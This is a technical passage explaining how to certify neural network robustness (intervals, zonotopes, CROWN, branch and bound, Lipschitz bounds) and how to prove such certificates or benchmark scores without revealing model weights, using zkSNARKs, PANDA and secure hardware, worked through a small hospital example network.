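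Statistical methods offer weaker evidence. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program and estimates robustness from samples. The result holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn from that program, so rare failures can remain.

### Proofs over a test set

Model owners advertise benchmark scores more often than certified bounds. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to verify such a score while keeping the weights private. The owner converts the model into a set of constraints with EZKL, runs it on every item in a public dataset, and generates a proof of inference for each answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights, so the owner cannot use a different model for the difficult items. A user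 who later doubts an answer can challenge the owner to prove that it came from a model with this hash.

The owner can publish all the individual proofs or combine them into one proof of the final score. Individual proofs reveal the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. But they let an auditor look for problems the owner did not advertise, such as a face-recognition model being much more accurate for white men than for other people. A combined proof of the average score would hide this.

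Total proving time grows with the size of the model and the dataset. For a small image-recognition network with 19,800 parameters, one proof took South and colleagues 3.1 seconds. At that speed, running the proofs one after another for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would take almost nine hours. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. The owner needs a new proof for every word or word fragment the model generates. The owner can deliver the answers immediately and generate the proofs later or in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

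South and colleagues also left some steps outside the proofs. They assumed a public tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered pieces, and fed its output to the language model. For an image generator, their proof covered only the decoder, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. To rely on the whole system, a user has to check the remaining steps separately.

These proofs establish the model's outputs on particular inputs. Suppose the hospital adds 100 misspelt versions of each patient report to its test set. It can then prove its accuracy on those versions, but a misspelling it left out may still change a prediction. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and this limit matters even more when the test inputs come from an attack. A clinic without the weights cannot search for the worst misspellings as effectively as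 the hospital can, and the hospital has an incentive to search badly. The clinic therefore has good reason to trust a score under attack only if it also knows that the agreed attack ran in full on the committed model.

Later work applied the same idea on secure hardware, which can handle larger models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran benchmarks inside a sealed region of an Amazon server and published a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, test code and dataset. Their model, a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was about 32,000 times as large as nanoGPT. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed region, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the result is still a score on chosen inputs. *Making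 AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends this approach to assessing grant applications, on the grounds that zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Checking random paths

Checking a random part of an inference takes less work than checking all of it. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to the value of every neuron in the run before it knows which ones the client will check. The client then picks a random output neuron and recalculates its value from the committed weights and the claimed values of the neurons that feed into it. Next, the client picks one of those neurons at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this back to the input. Checking isolated neurons works less well because two similar models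 often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

In the example network, checking a single path can miss a forgery. At x0, the correct ReLU outputs are h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5. A dishonest server claims h2 = 1.7, which changes the margin to −0.2 and flips the prediction. The client's check of the output succeeds because 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2. She then checks either h1 or h2, with equal probability, and discovers the forgery only if she checks h2.

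In general, if the widest layer has N neurons, a server that is free to cheat in any way can keep the chance of detection by one path at or below 1/N, by altering a single neuron in that layer. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, this is about 0.02%. If the client checks k independent paths, the chance of catching such a server is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k,

which is about 22% for 1,000 paths. It takes roughly 12,300 paths to reach 95%.

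The protocol is much better at catching a server that runs another model and commits to that model's real values, because the two models' values differ at many neurons. In tests with two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, all 176,100 random paths showed a measurable difference. The researchers also tried to forge values for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimization, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting the result. These failed attacks are encouraging, but they do not rule out the single-neuron forgery. The paper leaves security against arbitrary cheating as an open problem for language models. It suggests that two-class models are safe because a cheater can only flip the answer, but the forgery in the example network flips the answer and escapes detection half the time.

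The path protocol is attractive because it is fast. Committing to the values of a Llama-2-7B run took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system for language models, took 388 seconds on the same machine. Even a small chance of detection per query may deter a company that answers millions of queries and faces a large fine. A clinic that cares about one patient's result needs a higher chance of detection. A structurally complete proof provides this, because it catches a forged neuron anywhere in the network with near certainty. The path protocol also reveals the weights along each path, so the hospital could not use it in its current form. Each path concerns a single inference, so even checking every path would not give a robustness bound.

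### What evidence each claim needs

An owner who advertises a "verified" model could mean any of the following claims.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | The committed model gives output y for input x. | A structurally complete proof of inference, or a rerun by someone with the weights. Random paths give weaker evidence. |
| Benchmark accuracy | The committed model answers a stated share of a fixed test set correctly. | Evidence of correct inference for every item, the correct labels, and a check of the final count. |
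| Accuracy under tested attacks | The model keeps a stated accuracy on the inputs that particular attacks produce. | The same evidence for every attacked input, and evidence that the agreed attacks ran in full on the committed model. |
| Local bound | The margin stays positive throughout the box around x0. | A sound bound calculation over the whole committed graph, and a proof or rerun showing that it used the committed weights. |
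| Global bound | No change within the radius flips a confident prediction, whatever the input (in the symmetric version, to another confident one). | A sound calculation that covers all pairs of nearby inputs, tied to the committed model. Samples support only a statistical claim. |

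## How to compute a local robustness bound

The example network is small enough that we can find the lowest margin in a box by hand. At radius 0.4, the box around x0 = (1, 0.5) contains every input with x1 between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.9. Where z2 is positive, the margin is z1 − z2 = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. Where z2 is negative, the margin is z1 = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. The true minimum is therefore 0.2, and the network is robust at this radius.

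This argument needed two cases because the box contains inputs on both sides of z2 = 0. A ReLU whose input can take either sign within the box is called *unstable*. A network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has up to 2^1000 cases, so most methods don't check them all and instead accept a certified bound that may be lower than the true minimum.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation gives every number in the network a range instead of a single value. It stores each range as a centre m and a half-width r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres and half-widths are

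m′ = Wm + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight table without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

In the example network, z1 has centre 1.5 and z2 has centre 0.5. Both have half-width 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This gives

z1 in [0.7, 2.3], z2 in [−0.3, 1.3],

ReLU(z1) in [0.7, 2.3], ReLU(z2) in [0, 1.3].

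The interval method's lower bound on the margin is the smallest value of the first score minus the largest value of the second, 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. Because this bound is negative, the method fails to certify the claim, even though it is true.

Interval arithmetic fails here because it treats the two scores as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The first score is 0.7 only when x1 = 0.6, and the second is 1.3 only when x1 = 1.4, so no patient can have both scores. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example of the same problem. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although x − x is always 0.

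Part of this loss is easy to avoid. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) combine the margin with the last layer before they calculate any ranges for the scores. Suppose one score is h1 + h2 and the other is h2, with h1 in [0.7, 2.3] and h2 in [0, 1.3]. Bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. Subtracting one score from the other first leaves h1, which is at least 0.7. This does not help the example network, because its scores have no common term.

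The main advantage of intervals is speed, since the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are often loose on networks that weren't trained for them, but Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight interval bounds by penalizing poor worst-case scores and slowly increasing the radius from zero.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the dependencies that intervals lose. It writes every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. At radius 0.4, the inputs are

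x1 = 1 + 0.4·e1, x2 = 0.5 + 0.4·e2.

Weighted sums of such expressions are exact:

z1 = 1.5 + 0.4·e1 + 0.4·e2

z2 = 0.5 + 0.4·e1 − 0.4·e2

An expression's range extends above and below its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For z2, this gives 0.5 ± 0.8, the same range as before. But if a later layer subtracts z2 from z1, the terms in e1 now cancel.

ReLU needs an approximation when it is unstable. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, present a system called DeepZ that encloses the ReLU in a sloping band. For an input z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, it uses

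λ = u/(u − l), μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

ReLU(z) = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new,

where e_new is a fresh noise symbol. As e_new goes from −1 to 1, the right-hand side covers everything between λ·z and λ·z + 2μ, and the ReLU lies in that band throughout the range. Among the bands that a zonotope can represent, Singh and colleagues chose the one with the smallest area.

For z2, λ = 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and μ is about 0.122. The other ReLU is stable and leaves z1 unchanged, so the margin is

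g = 0.972 + 0.075·e1 + 0.725·e2 − 0.122·e3.

Its lowest value is 0.972 − 0.922 = 0.05, which is positive. The zonotope certifies the claim that intervals could not.

A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, so the calculation slows down as the radius grows. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be robust, it verified 97% of the claims at radius 0.1 in about 5 seconds each. At radius 0.3, it verified 37% and took about 17 seconds each. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it still verified 97% at radius 0.1, but took more than two minutes per image. DeepZ also widens its ranges to allow for floating-point rounding errors, which many faster tools ignore.

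### Linear bounds with CROWN

CROWN, the method PANDA uses, computes a weighted sum of the inputs that never exceeds the margin in the box. The minimum of this sum is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the margin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, obtain the sum by enclosing each activation between two straight lines and working backwards from the output.

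For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the lines depend on the signs of l and u:

- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and both lines are z.
- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0, and both lines are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, then a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l), where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line in the last case joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower line, Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. The two lines need not be parallel, unlike the edges of a zonotope's band. Sigmoid, tanh and other curved activations also fit between two lines, usually tangents or lines through the ends of the curve.

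The backward calculation maintains an inequality of the form "margin ≥ A·h + d", where h is the list of one layer's outputs, A is a list of coefficients and d is a constant.

1. Start at the last layer. A is the row of weights for the predicted class minus the row for the rival class, and d is the difference of their biases.
2. Replace each activation's output by one of its lines. A positive coefficient needs the lower line. A negative coefficient needs the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Split A into A₊ = max(A, 0) and A₋ = min(A, 0), and write the lower and upper lines as a_L·z + b_L and a_U·z + b_U. Then, neuron by neuron, A becomes A₊·a_L + A₋·a_U, and d grows by the sum of A₊·b_L + A₋·b_U over all the neurons.
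3. Replace each z by Wh + b, where h now stands for the outputs of the layer before. This adds A·b to d and turns A into AW.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until h is the input x. The result is a bound, margin ≥ A·x + d, that holds throughout the box.
5. Turn the linear bound into a number. In the worst case, every input moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, so the margin is at least

A·x0 + d − ε·(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

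In the example network, A starts as (1, −1) and d as 0. The first ReLU is stable, so z1 replaces it exactly. The second has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, which has slope 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and intercept 0.8125 · 0.3 = 0.24375. Step 2 therefore gives

g ≥ z1 − 0.8125·z2 − 0.24375.

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 gives

g ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375.

At x0, the right-hand side is 0.85. The coefficients add up to 2, so changing each input by up to 0.4 can lower the right-hand side by at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.05, so the claim holds.

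The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs a range for every neuron before it can bound the margin. With one hidden layer, these ranges come directly from the weighted sums. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the backward calculation for each layer in turn, using the ranges of the earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues report that the computation time for m layers of n neurons grows in proportion to m²n³.

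CROWN and the zonotope gave the same answer because only the upper line mattered, and it is the same in both methods. They differ when a bound depends on the lower line, as the bound on the highest margin in the box does. With a = 1, CROWN gives g ≤ z1 − z2 = 2·x2 ≤ 1.8, which is exact. The zonotope's lower edge has slope 0.8125, which gives a limit of about 1.89.

This freedom to choose the lower line improves the bound on larger networks. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, also uses parallel lines, and DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision in tests by Singh and colleagues. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.00997 with CROWN and 0.00823 with Fast-Lin. CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core, and Fast-Lin took 1.5. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, CROWN's radius was 26%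 larger than Fast-Lin's.

### A failed certificate does not show fragility

At radius 0.45, the ranges widen slightly, to [0.6, 2.4] for z1 and [−0.4, 1.4] for z2. The upper line for the second ReLU now has slope 1.4/1.8, or about 0.778, and intercept 0.311. The same steps give

g ≥ 0.222·x1 + 1.778·x2 − 0.311.

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.1, at the corner (0.55, 0.05), so CROWN cannot certify the claim, even though the claim is true. The margin is still 2·x2 where z2 is positive and x1 + x2 where z2 is negative, so its true minimum is 0.1.

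At the corner where the bound is lowest, z2 is 0.5, so the real ReLU outputs 0.5 while the upper line gives 0.7. This gap of 0.2 turns a real margin of 0.1 into a calculated bound of −0.1. A different straight line would not help, because any line that stays above the ReLU has to pass on or above both ends of its graph, and so cannot dip below the line that CROWN uses.

This happens because CROWN is incomplete. At radius 0.6, where the network really is fragile, the limit is also negative, at −0.55. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, reports "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to decide, which is more accurate than "not robust".

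A failed attack is equally inconclusive. Gowal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten eight for which a standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, failed to change a network's prediction. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same radius that made the network predict a two. There is usually a gap between the largest radius that a hospital can certify and the smallest at which somebody finds a counterexample, and within that gap robustness is neither proved nor disproved.

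*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between a verifier's precision and the amount of computation it needs. It also states that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is both exact and fast on every network. With more time, an owner can still get an exact answer for many networks.

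### Splitting into cases

Complete methods automate the argument by cases. *Branch and bound* starts with a quick bound such as CROWN's. If the bound is not positive, the method picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In each case, that ReLU is linear, so the bound needs no approximation for it. The method stops splitting cases with a positive bound and splits the others again.

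The example network at radius 0.45 needs one split, on z2.

- If z2 ≥ 0, then ReLU(z2) = z2, and the margin is z1 − z2 = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If z2 ≤ 0, then ReLU(z2) = 0, and the margin is z1 = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

Every input in the box belongs to at least one of the cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the box. The hospital now has the certificate it could not get from CROWN alone.

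The same procedure can refute a false claim. At radius 0.6, the case z2 ≥ 0 includes the known counterexample (1, −0.1), so the claim is false. Once the splits have fixed every unstable ReLU, the margin is a single weighted sum within each case, and a standard optimization program can find its exact minimum. The number of cases is finite, so the method eventually decides every claim, at least in exact arithmetic. But each split can double the number of cases, so the method may take too long to be practical.

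The 0.6 in the second case above is lower than it needs to be. It comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), where z2 is positive, so the corner does not even belong to that case. To take the condition z2 ≤ 0 into account, choose a number β ≥ 0 and add β·z2 to the bound. Since z2 is not positive in this case, the addition can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

g ≥ z1 + β·z2 = (1 + β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2.

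With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1, which is at least 1.1, the true minimum for this case. Tighter bounds settle more cases without further splitting.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used complete verifier, works this way. The "beta" refers to the multipliers for the split conditions, and the "alpha" to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts step by step to raise the bound instead of fixing them at 0 or 1. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out combinations of values that the lines would allow but the network cannot produce. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN came first in that year's edition of the field's annual competition. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proved the claim or found a counterexample, lost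 150 for a wrong answer, and got none if it ran out of time.

In practice, a complete method has a time limit, so it can also end without an answer. When Gowal and colleagues measured the robustness of their networks, they gave an exact solver 10 minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a weaker method, and if that failed too, they counted the image as one an attacker could exploit. This scoring is cautious because it can only understate the network's robustness. But the images counted this way are undecided, so the hospital should not tell a clinic that the model fails on them.

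### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change. If moving every input by at most ε changes the margin by at most K·ε, then

g(x) ≥ g(x0) − K·ε for every x in the box,

and the network is robust at every radius below g(x0)/K. The simplest way to find such a K is to multiply limits for the individual layers. In the example network, moving both inputs by up to ε changes each weighted sum by at most 2ε. ReLU cannot enlarge a change, and subtracting the second score from the first can at most add the two changes together. This gives K = 4 and, at radius 0.4, a margin of at least 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is no better than intervals.

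The smallest valid K for this network is 2, which would give the true minimum, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Finding it requires checking how the margin responds under every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, which again means too many cases. Zhang and colleagues describe bounds built from the layers' weight matrices as potentially very loose. Fast-Lip refines this approach by bounding the rate of change only near the given input. It certified an average radius of 0.00264 on the four-layer MNIST network, about a quarter of CROWN's. On the CIFAR-10 network, its radius was about a twentieth of CROWN's. CLEVER also uses the rate of change and scales to large networks, but its score is a statistical estimate, not a certified bound.

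A global K does not depend on x0, so a hospital that has established K once can compute a radius for each new patient from the margin alone.

### Choosing a method for a claim that must be proved

A hospital that plans to prove its bound in zero knowledge will also have to prove the calculation, so it has to consider more than how tight the bound is. The table gives the radius below which each method certifies the example network at x0.

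| Method | Certifies below radius | Cost of the bound | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 | About two runs of the network | The range of every neuron |
| Lipschitz, layer by layer | 0.25 | One pass over the weights, plus the margin at x0 | The limit for each layer, their product and the margin at x0 |
| Zonotopes | 0.417 | Grows with the number of unstable ReLUs | All the coefficients, and a valid band for each unstable ReLU |
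| CROWN | 0.417 | A backward calculation for each layer | The matrix products, the split by sign, and two valid lines per neuron |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 (exact) | A new bound for each case | The bound in every case, and that the cases cover the whole box |

CROWN is the best starting point for most networks. It suits a proof system because its steps are mainly matrix multiplications, in an order that depends only on the public architecture. On PANDA's largest MNIST network, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN took 0.44 seconds and the proof took 226 seconds. Zhong and colleagues point out that the prover can search for good lines outside the proof and then prove only that the chosen lines are valid. The hospital can therefore take extra time to optimize the slopes, as alpha-beta-CROWN does, and the proof only has to show that each slope lies between 0 and 1.

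If CROWN fails, the hospital should first try a smaller radius. Because the lines change with ε, Zhang and colleagues use repeated halving to find the largest radius that CROWN can certify. For the example network, this search ends just below 0.417. A certificate at 0.41 may serve the clinic nearly as well as one at 0.45.

Splitting is worthwhile when the radius matters and a few splits are enough. Each case needs its own bound, so proving 100 cases on PANDA's largest network would take over six hours if each took as long as a full certificate. The number of cases and the choice of neurons might also reveal something about the weights. Branch and bound is still useful before any proof exists, because the hospital can run it privately to find out whether a failed claim is true. If the claim has a counterexample, optimizing slopes won't help.

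Intervals make sense if the hospital is willing to train its model for them. The calculation to be proved is then much shorter, but training takes more work and the model may be less accurate. The results also depend heavily on the task. With interval training, Gowal and colleagues could not verify a correct and stable prediction for 8.05% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, or for 67.96% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of only 8/255. Zonotopes are a reasonable choice when the proof also has to account for rounding. Zhong and colleagues cite Azkaban, a system that proves zonotope bounds and accounts for rounding, but they report that PANDA proves faster and produces much smaller proofs. For models too large for any of these methods, randomized smoothing offers a statistical guarantee about a version of the model that averages over random noise.

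## How to prove the bound without revealing the weights

Anyone who has the example network's weights can check in a few minutes that CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 0.05 at radius 0.4. The clinic doesn't have the weights, so the hospital has to show that this arithmetic is correct for the committed network while keeping the numbers hidden. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, splits the calculation into many small equations and inequalities and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy each one.

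### What is public and what is secret

The hospital and the clinic first agree on the input x0, the radius ε, the network's architecture and the claim. PANDA writes the claim as

C·f(x) ≤ u for every x in the box,

where f(x) is the list of scores, C is a table of numbers and u is a list of limits. For the example network, C = (−1, 1) and u = 0 give the claim that the high-risk score minus the low-risk score is never above 0. This is the same as a margin of at least 0. Setting u to −0.04 would claim a margin of at least 0.04.

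The clinic should read C before it relies on a certificate. Each row of C compares the predicted class with one other class, so C needs nine rows for a network that recognizes ten digits. If C has only one row, the certificate leaves eight of the other classes unchecked.

The hospital keeps the weights secret, along with the *transcript*, which is every number CROWN computed to reach the bound. The transcript contains the range of each neuron, the two lines that bound each activation, and the coefficients after each backward step, along with their positive and negative parts. The clinic receives only commitments to these numbers. The hospital can reuse the commitment to the weights across certificates, but each new input or radius needs a new transcript and proof.

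Since x0 is public, the hospital needs a patient's consent to use their real record in a certificate that anyone may download. Without consent, it would have to certify invented records that resemble real ones.

### Running CROWN outside the proof

The hospital first runs CROWN on its own computer, with rounded numbers but no cryptography. It then proves that the results satisfy a set of constraints. Leaving the search for those results out of the proof saves the most work where CROWN has to look for a good line.

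Curved activations such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, are the main case. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve again at a point τ, where

slope of tanh at τ = (tanh(τ) − tanh(−1.5)) / (τ + 1.5).

A program can solve this by improving a guess until it settles, here at about 0.63. PANDA's proof shows only that the finished line stays above the curve, so the hospital can switch to a better search without changing the proof system. Proving the search too would add constraints for every neuron each time the guess improved. A careless search harms only the hospital, because it gives a looser bound or a line that fails the check.

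After CROWN finishes, the hospital must commit to the whole transcript before it learns the random points at which the proof will test its numbers. Otherwise, it could invent a false transcript that passes the tests at those points. In a certificate that anyone can check, a hash of the commitments supplies the points, so changing one committed number changes all the points. The commitment scheme, Hyrax, needs no trusted setup.

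### Matrix products at random points

CROWN mainly multiplies tables of numbers. In the example at radius 0.4, one step multiplies the coefficients A = (1, −0.8125) by the weights W = ((1, 1), (1, −1)), which gives A′ = (0.1875, 1.8125).

Suppose the hospital swaps the two results and claims A′ = (1.8125, 0.1875). The calculated bound rises from 0.05 to 0.8625, although the true minimum margin is 0.2. Somebody with the tables could repeat the multiplication, but Freivalds' algorithm is a cheaper way to catch the error. It multiplies both sides by a random column of numbers, such as v = (3, 5):

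claimed result: 1.8125 · 3 + 0.1875 · 5 = 6.375

from the factors: W·v = (8, −2), and A·(8, −2) = 8 + 1.625 = 9.625

The correct A′ gives 9.625 both ways, so the mismatch reveals the swap. The swapped A′ passes only if the two entries of v are equal, which practically never happens because PANDA's number system has about 2^254 elements. For two tables of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, ordinary multiplication takes about 1.07 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while Freivalds' check takes about 3.1 million.

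Freivalds' algorithm still requires the tables, which the clinic is not allowed to see. The *sum-check* protocol avoids this problem by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about single values of committed polynomials. PANDA uses Justin Thaler's version of the protocol for matrix products.

As in the commitment to the weights, each table becomes a polynomial that returns the right entry at each position:

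A(k) = 1 − 1.8125k, W(k, s) = 1 − 2ks, A′(s) = 0.1875 + 1.625s.

The product is correct if A′(s) = A(0)·W(0, s) + A(1)·W(1, s) for every s. The check then takes four steps. (The decimals are for readability, since the real system uses whole numbers that wrap around.)

1. The clinic picks a random s, say 5. The hospital opens its commitment to A′ at this point and shows that A′(5) = 8.3125.
2. The hospital sends the polynomial p(k) = A(k)·W(k, 5) = 1 − 11.8125k + 18.125k². The clinic checks that p(0) + p(1) = 1 + 7.3125 = 8.3125.
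3. The clinic picks a random k, say 3, and computes p(3) = 128.6875.
4. The hospital opens A(3) = −4.4375 and W(3, 5) = −29. Their product is 128.6875, so the clinic accepts.

If the hospital had committed to the swapped coefficients, A′(5) would be −6.3125. The correct p adds up to 8.3125, so the hospital would have to send a different quadratic polynomial in step 2. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so step 4 would expose the lie for almost any k.

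A sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds, because each round fixes one binary digit of k and halves the number of terms. The clinic therefore does very little work to check the sum. Opening W(3, 5) in step 4 ties the sum to the committed weights.

### Lookup tables for signs and ranges

Some of CROWN's steps, such as splitting the coefficients by sign, involve no multiplication. Taking the larger of a number and zero doesn't fit into a short polynomial equation, so PANDA uses a public table that lists every possible number next to its ReLU. For whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table would be

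(−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2).

The example's coefficients start as (1, −1). The hospital proves that the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 0) are in the table, so the positive part is (1, 0). It repeats this with the signs reversed to show that the negative part is (0, −1).

A *lookup argument* proves that all the numbers on a hidden list occur in a public table, without revealing which ones. PANDA uses a method called LogUp-GKR, which compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the hidden numbers are 1, 1 and 2, and the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3. The hospital commits to how often it uses each entry, here 0, 2, 1 and 0 times. For a random X, it then proves that

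1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 2) = 0/X + 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 2) + 0/(X − 3).

At X = 5, both sides equal 5/6. If one of the hidden numbers were 7, the left side would contain 1/(X − 7), and no choice of counts could make the sides equal for more than a tiny share of the possible values of X. For pairs such as (−1, 0), a random multiplier first merges the two numbers into one. The hospital proves the sums with more rounds of sum-check, so the clinic never sees the separate fractions.

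The same tool proves inequalities. In arithmetic that wraps around, −1 is the same as the largest number in the system, so "at least zero" has no meaning without an upper limit. PANDA uses a table of the whole numbers from 0 to the largest value that can legitimately occur, so negative numbers are not in the table.

Range checks also keep the rounding honest. With a scale of 100, the hospital stores 0.81 and 0.30 as 81 and 30. Their product, 2,430, has a scale of 10,000, and returning to the old scale means dividing by 100 and rounding down to 24. The hospital proves that

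2,430 = 100 · 24 + 30,

and that the remainder, 30, lies between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, it could claim a result of 50 with a remainder of −2,570, and the equation would still hold.

### The lines around ReLU

At radius 0.4, the second weighted sum z2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3, and CROWN's upper line for its ReLU is 0.8125·z + 0.24375. The hospital has to prove that this line stays above the ReLU over the whole range. Two equations are enough:

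at z = −0.3: 0.8125 · (−0.3) + 0.24375 = 0 = ReLU(−0.3)

at z = 1.3: 0.8125 · 1.3 + 0.24375 = 1.3 = ReLU(1.3)

ReLU's graph bends upwards, so a straight line that joins two of its points lies on or above the graph between them. If the hospital lowered the intercept to 0.1 to get a better bound, the line would be −0.14375 at the left end, and the first equation would fail.

The lower line is a·z. Since ReLU(z) is never below 0 or z, the lines for a = 0 and a = 1 are valid for every z. The hospital proves that a is 0 or 1 with the single equation a(a − 1) = 0. To use slopes in between, as alpha-beta-CROWN does, it replaces the equation with a check that 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

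These conditions also work for stable ReLUs. If the range is entirely positive, the line through the two ends is z itself, and if it is entirely negative, the line is 0. The hospital therefore doesn't have to reveal information about the weights to the clinic by declaring which ReLUs are unstable.

The two equations give little assurance if the hospital can choose the range. At radius 0.6, where (1, −0.1) is a counterexample, z2 ranges from −0.7 to 1.7. If the hospital could claim a range of −0.7 to 0 instead, it could use 0 as the upper line. The bound on the margin would then be the smallest value of z1, which is 0.3, and the network would receive a certificate despite the counterexample. PANDA prevents this by requiring the hospital to prove each range from the weights, the public input and the public radius before using it for a line.

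### Four points for sigmoid and tanh

A curve such as tanh bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so a line through two of its points may cross it between them. The hospital cannot check every point, and a sample could miss the crossing. Zhong and colleagues found that checking four points is enough for any smooth, bounded, increasing curve that changes its direction of bending once, at zero.

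Let h(z) = a·z + b be the upper line, σ the S-shaped curve, and l and u the ends of the range. The gap h(z) − σ(z) must not be negative anywhere between l and u. Because the gap is smooth, its lowest value is either at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has the same slope as the line. The slope of the curve rises to a maximum at zero and then falls, so it can equal a at most once on each side of zero. Call these points z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. They coincide if a is the maximum slope. If the gap is not negative at l, u, z1 and z2, it is not negative anywhere in the range.

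The points z1 and z2 can lie outside the range, and the gap there is then irrelevant. The obvious remedy is for the hospital to declare, for each point, whether it lies to the left of the range, inside it or to the right. But the range comes from the weights, so the declarations would leak information about them. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace the cases with two conditions that are the same for every neuron:

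h(z1) − σ(z1) ≥ 0

(u − z2) · (h(z2) − σ(z2)) ≥ 0

If z2 is left of u, the first factor of the product is positive, so the gap at z2 must be zero or more. If z2 is right of u, the first factor is negative, so the gap must be zero or less. This matches CROWN's upper lines, which have a gap of zero or less beyond the end of the range even though they are upper lines.

For tanh between −1.5 and 0.2, CROWN joins the two ends of the curve with a line whose slope is about 0.649. The curve has this slope at −0.682 and 0.682. At −0.682 the line is at −0.375, above the curve's −0.593, so the first condition holds. At 0.682 the line is at 0.510, below the curve's 0.593. But this point lies beyond 0.2, so the product (0.2 − 0.682) · (0.510 − 0.593) = (−0.482) · (−0.083) = 0.040 is positive, and the second condition holds as well.

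If the real range is −1.5 to 1.5 and the hospital submits the same line, it is still on or above the curve at both ends, so a check of the ends alone would accept the line. But the factor u − z2 is now 0.818, which makes the product negative. The proof therefore fails, as it should, because the line dips below the curve at 0.682.

The conditions are stricter than necessary. If the hospital raised the line for the shorter range by 0.2, the line would still be a valid upper line, but it would fail the check because the gap at 0.682 would become positive and the product negative. This strictness doesn't cause the hospital problems in practice, since Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN selects always pass in exact arithmetic. The conditions for the lower line mirror those for the upper one.

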